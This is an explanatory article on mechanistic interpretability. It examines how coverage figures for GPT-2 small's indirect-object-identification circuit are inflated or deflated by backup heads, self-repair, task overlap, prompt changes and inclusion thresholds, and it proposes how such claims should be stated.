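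The original 26-head circuit, published in 2022, already includes head 10.7 as a negative name mover. Ahmad and colleagues describe the head as an addition to that circuit, taken from later work on copy suppression. Anyone who therefore added it to the 2022 list would count it twice.

The two totals differ by only two heads, or 1.4 percentage points, which understates the disagreement between the circuits. If the missing heads are the fuzzy ones, the lists share 23 heads, and four others each appear on only one list.

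### How backups inflate coverage

A head usually counts as explained once it has a label, however little work went into the label. Wang and colleagues say they did not thoroughly investigate the varied behaviour of the eight backups, yet each backup adds as much to the 18.1% as name mover 9.9 does. McDougall and colleagues devoted a whole paper to head 10.7 and could account for 76.9% of its effect. In the circuit total, that head counts as no better understood than a backup such as 9.7, which the 2022 paper describes in two conflicting ways.

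The explanations of some other heads are also incomplete. Wang and colleagues list checks they did not have time to run on the duplicate-token and induction heads. They knew that these heads send the S-inhibition heads a signal about the position of the first "John", but not what the signal consists of. They expected it to encode the distance between the two mentions.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found instead that the signal mostly records whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and". To test this, they took the two layers that contain the induction heads and replaced their output at the second "John" with output from altered sentences. In one set, they changed the names and added filler text that shifted every position, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept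 93% of its logit difference, measured against zeroing that output. In another set, they changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model kept just 44%. Other substitutes for "and" gave between 29% and 68%.

This advanced the understanding of the circuit, but coverage stayed at 18.1% because the induction heads had been counted as explained since 2022.

Backups also inflate coverage by adding heads without adding functions. The three name movers and eight backups make up 42% of the circuit's heads and 7.6% of the model's, but they do essentially one job on this task, moving "Mary" to the output. Including the backups increases the number of heads in the circuit by 44%, from 18 to 26, but doesn't change the three-step account of how the model solves the task. A model that did the same job with one large head would have lower coverage, although researchers would understand it just as well.

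Coverage figures are probably inflated most by the assumption that a label based on one task describes everything a head does. There were signs against this as early as 2022, when Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on repeated sequences of random tokens. Most of the name movers and backups helped to predict the next token, even though the sequences were not sentences about people.

### What a survey of all 144 heads shows

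Kissane and colleagues looked at every head in GPT-2 small without starting from a task. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer. This is a small network that rewrites the layer's output as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature ideally has one meaning. A feature can draw on several heads, so they calculated how much of it belongs to each:

*Head's share of a feature* = size of that head's part of the feature / total size of all 12 heads' parts

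They then took the ten features with the largest share for each head, looked at the text that activated them and noted any pattern.

The survey gives at least three possible coverage figures. The researchers inspected all 144 heads (100%), and their summary describes 43 notable ones (30%). They found only 14 heads (9.7%) whose ten features were all closely related, as one would expect of a head with a single role. Another eight came close, four seemed to have two roles, and the remaining 118 had more varied features.

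Eleven of the 43 notable heads are also in the IOI circuit. The two descriptions broadly agree for five of them: 3.0, 4.11, 5.5, 6.9 and name mover 9.9. For the other six they differ:

| Head | Role in the IOI circuit | Main pattern in the 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate-token head | The word "of" |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition head | Phrases that give reasons, such as "just because" |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | Specific concepts, such as actions done to eyes |
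| 10.1 | Backup name mover | Physical or spatial properties, such as "up" or "hard" |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | Official titles |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | Completing a word from its capital letter |

The four backups in this table are the ones that most resemble name movers on IOI sentences, so if any backups count as explained by the IOI study, these should. But none of them has name moving as its main pattern in the survey. Kissane and colleagues mark 9.0 and 10.10 as possibly having a single role, which in both cases is something other than name moving.

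Ablations show that a fifth IOI backup head, 10.2, matters for other tasks too. Its top features suggested two unrelated ones, copying digits from earlier text (as in "Image 2/8" followed by "Image 5/8") and completing web addresses. Kissane and colleagues built a set of prompts for each task and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Removing 10.2 did the most damage on both tasks.

The survey examined only ten features per head, so one prominent role can crowd out the others, and 9.7% is probably too high an estimate of the share of heads with a single role. The method also favours features that depend mostly on one head, so it will miss jobs that several heads share. It is weakest in the layers that contain the backups. When Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention output of layers 7 to 11 with the autoencoders' reconstruction, the model's predictions on IOI sentences changed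 noticeably, which suggests that the features there leave out something the task needs. The survey could therefore have missed name moving in the four backups where it found none, even if those heads do it often.

Combining the two lists would give 43 + 26 − 11 = 58 heads, or 40% of those in the model. That number would be hard to interpret because it mixes heads that an experiment tested on one task with heads that a person described after reading ten features.

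Researchers haven't settled on a better total in more recent work. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* counts connections between heads instead, and keeps 3.7% of those it tested. HeadVis, a tool published in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread in 2026, plots a model's heads by any of several metrics so that researchers can start with the extreme cases. This should make surveys quicker, but researchers still have to study a high-scoring head to explain it.

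### How compensation lowers coverage

Self-repair also pushes coverage down, because single ablations undervalue heads whose loss the rest of the network makes up for. The figures in *Conditional Co-Ablation* show how large the effect can be. The intact model's logit difference was 2.57, and the three name movers and eight backups account for very different shares of it under different measurements:

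| Measurement of the 11 heads | Logits | Share of the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the losses from removing each head alone | 0.67 | 26% |
| Loss from removing all 11 together | 1.30 | 51% |
| Sum of their direct contributions | 3.09 | 120% |

The last figure can exceed 100% because other heads subtract from the answer. Someone who relied on single ablations would conclude that these eleven heads explain about a quarter of the behaviour and might look elsewhere for the rest, much of which comes from the same heads.

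A threshold makes the error worse. When heads are ablated one at a time, a cut-off of 5% of the logit difference would exclude both the typical name mover (4%) and the typical backup (2%), so the circuit could lose its entire last step.

Inflation and deflation don't reliably cancel out, because they affect different heads. A list might include three backups that hardly respond to damage, omit three that do, and still have the right total. Something like this may be true of the 2022 list, which includes head 10.1 but not 11.6.

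### Adding up circuits from several tasks

One circuit covers a small part of a model, so the obvious way to raise coverage is to study more tasks and combine the results. The total grows more slowly when the tasks share more heads.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with the Colored Objects task. The prompt describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of one of them. GPT-2 small does this poorly, so they used GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, and repeated the IOI analysis on that model.

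They report that the two circuits share 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. The Colored Objects circuit lacks three S-inhibition heads and a negative mover that the IOI circuit has, and it adds three "content gatherer" heads, which pass along which object the question is about. These figures are consistent if 32 is the number of distinct heads across both circuits, with 29 in the IOI circuit and 28 in the other. Adding the two sizes would count the shared heads twice and give 57, or 15% of the model's heads. Counting each head once gives 32, or 8%.

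The 78% overlap is uncertain. Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of the search, and a different cut-off could change the figure. They also compared both circuits with a third, for predicting a year later than a given one, but there they divided the number of shared components by the size of the third circuit alone. It had 18 components and shared four with the Colored Objects circuit, which they report as 22%. Dividing by all the components in either circuit, as they appear to have done for the 78%, would give roughly 10%. They say that measuring overlap is an unsolved problem, partly because researchers have no well-defined rule for which components belong to a circuit.

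The four heads missing from the Colored Objects circuit were also active. The S-inhibition heads attended to all the colours without singling out the wrong ones, so they slightly hurt the answer. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The heads could evidently help with the task but didn't in the undisturbed model, so whether to count them is much the same question as whether to count a backup head.

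Different tasks seem to share fewer individual heads in larger models. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the most influence on the output for IOI and for Colored Objects. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. But at least four of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL also acted as movers on Colored Objects. A larger model may have more heads that can do the same job, with different ones having the most influence on each task. If so, adding up circuits would keep raising the number of heads but reveal few new functions.

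#### When a backup on one task is a primary head on another

A small invented model can show how backups complicate these totals. It has ten heads and performs two tasks. On task X, heads A and B are primary and C is a backup. On task Y, heads C and D are primary and E is a backup.

| Rule | Circuit for X | Circuit for Y | Heads in either circuit | Heads in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary heads only | A, B | C, D | 4 (40%) | 0 |
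| Primary heads and backups | A, B, C | C, D, E | 5 (50%) | 1 |

When researchers have studied only task X, the two rules give 20% and 30%, and C accounts for the whole difference. Once they have also studied task Y, C counts under both rules, and E accounts for the remaining difference. Each backup head that turns out to be a primary head in another task reduces the difference. The choice of rule therefore matters most when researchers have studied few tasks, as in GPT-2 small.

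The rule also affects whether a discovery raises coverage. If researchers include backups and then discover C's main job on task Y, coverage doesn't rise because C was already on the list, even though they have just learned the most important thing about it. This happened with head 10.2. It was counted as a backup in 2022, so finding that it copies digits and completes web addresses didn't increase the number of explained heads.

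The choice of search method also affects the overlap. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared the circuits for pairs of tasks in several models. Under RelP, one of its two methods for scoring components, the two circuits shared between 11% and 31% of their combined components, and the overlap was larger under the other method. Most of the shared components were MLP blocks, while heads tended to belong to only one of the two tasks. A total that counts only heads would therefore grow faster with each new task than one that includes MLPs.

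### Whether the list survives a change of prompt

If a small change in wording required different heads, the 18.1% figure would apply only to a set of templates, not to the whole task. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this with prompts on which the circuit should fail. One version adds "Mary was happy" to the middle of the sentence, much like the extra sentences in the 2022 test, so both names occur twice. Another adds a further sentence about Mary, so her name occurs three times.

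| | Original prompts | "Mary" twice | "Mary" three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 3.48 | 2.12 | 1.23 |
| Original circuit's logit difference | 3.12 | 2.72 | 3.17 |
| Original circuit as a share of the model | 90% | 129% | 259% |
| Heads in the revised circuit | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Connections in the revised circuit | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Revised circuit as a share of the model | 90% | 77% | 79% |

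The original circuit did far better than the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. Isolating the circuit cuts off every path outside it, including those that the repetition-detecting heads need to detect the second "Mary". Those heads could then detect only the repeated "John", so the circuit was almost bound to answer "Mary". In the full model they detect both repetitions, and the logit difference is smaller.

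To correct this, Nainani and colleagues restored the routes from the extra mentions of "Mary", adding ten connections for each mention. The list of heads stayed the same. They describe this as 100% overlap in heads, and 92% and 85% overlap in connections.

Some of that stability comes from the method. They started with the original circuit and added to it, so none of the original 26 heads could drop out. The percentages for connections are just 110/120 and 110/130. They looked for new heads by measuring each head's direct effect on the output, and found no additional name movers. But they measured this in the intact model, where the same procedure had failed to reveal the backups in 2022. The revised circuits also fall more than 20% short of the model, so they are still missing something.

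Nainani and colleagues concentrate on the name mover, S-inhibition, duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, which make up 16 of the 26. The evidence that these 16 keep the same functions is fairly good, since the heads that mattered at each step were largely the same as before. For the eight backups, the study shows only that they were on the list at the start and stayed there. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2022 knockout on these prompts to see whether the same eight heads take over.

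Other studies suggest that complete stability would be unusual. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared two prompt styles on the same tasks and found that, on average, the styles shared 73% of a task's "lexical task heads". *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) discusses Merullo's and Nainani's findings and concludes that researchers should assume neither reuse nor its absence in a new setting.

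### What a coverage claim needs to state

Published choices about the IOI circuit alone, in one model on one task, give anything from 9% to 19% of the heads:

| Version of the circuit | Heads | Share of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler circuit with the smallest faithfulness gap | 13 | 9.0% |
| Heads with a minimality score of at least 10% | 15 | 10.4% |
| 2022 list without backups | 18 | 12.5% |
| Heads with a minimality score of at least 5% | 21 | 14.6% |
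| Version in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* | 24 | 16.7% |
| 2022 list | 26 | 18.1% |
| Total given in the two conference abstracts | 28 | 19.4% |

None of these is simply wrong, but a percentage quoted without its assumptions could be any of them. A reader would need to know:

- the unit, because the same 26 heads are 18.1% of the heads and 1.1% of the head-position pairs;
- the task and the prompts, because most heads do other things on other text;
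- the ablation, including what replaces a removed output and which components keep running, because a circuit can outperform the model when the ablation cuts off misleading information;
- the threshold for including a head, because the importance scores decline gradually and have no natural cut-off;
- the treatment of backups, including which heads the researchers removed to find them.

The result should also be a range, with a reason for each end. For the IOI circuit, a reasonable statement would be: "On IOI sentences with two names, researchers have assigned a role to between 18 and 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads (12.5% to 18.1%). The lower figure covers heads identified in the intact model. The higher figure adds eight heads whose direct effect was above 2% after mean ablation of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. Both figures exclude MLPs."

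This is longer than "18% of the heads", but another researcher could check it and could tell whether a later figure of 20% meant that someone had explained more of the model or had only changed the threshold. It still doesn't show how well anyone understands each head. A separate column could record the quality of the evidence, such as whether a head has been tested on ordinary text or only on IOI sentences. By that standard, head 10.7 would rank near the top and most of the backups near the bottom.
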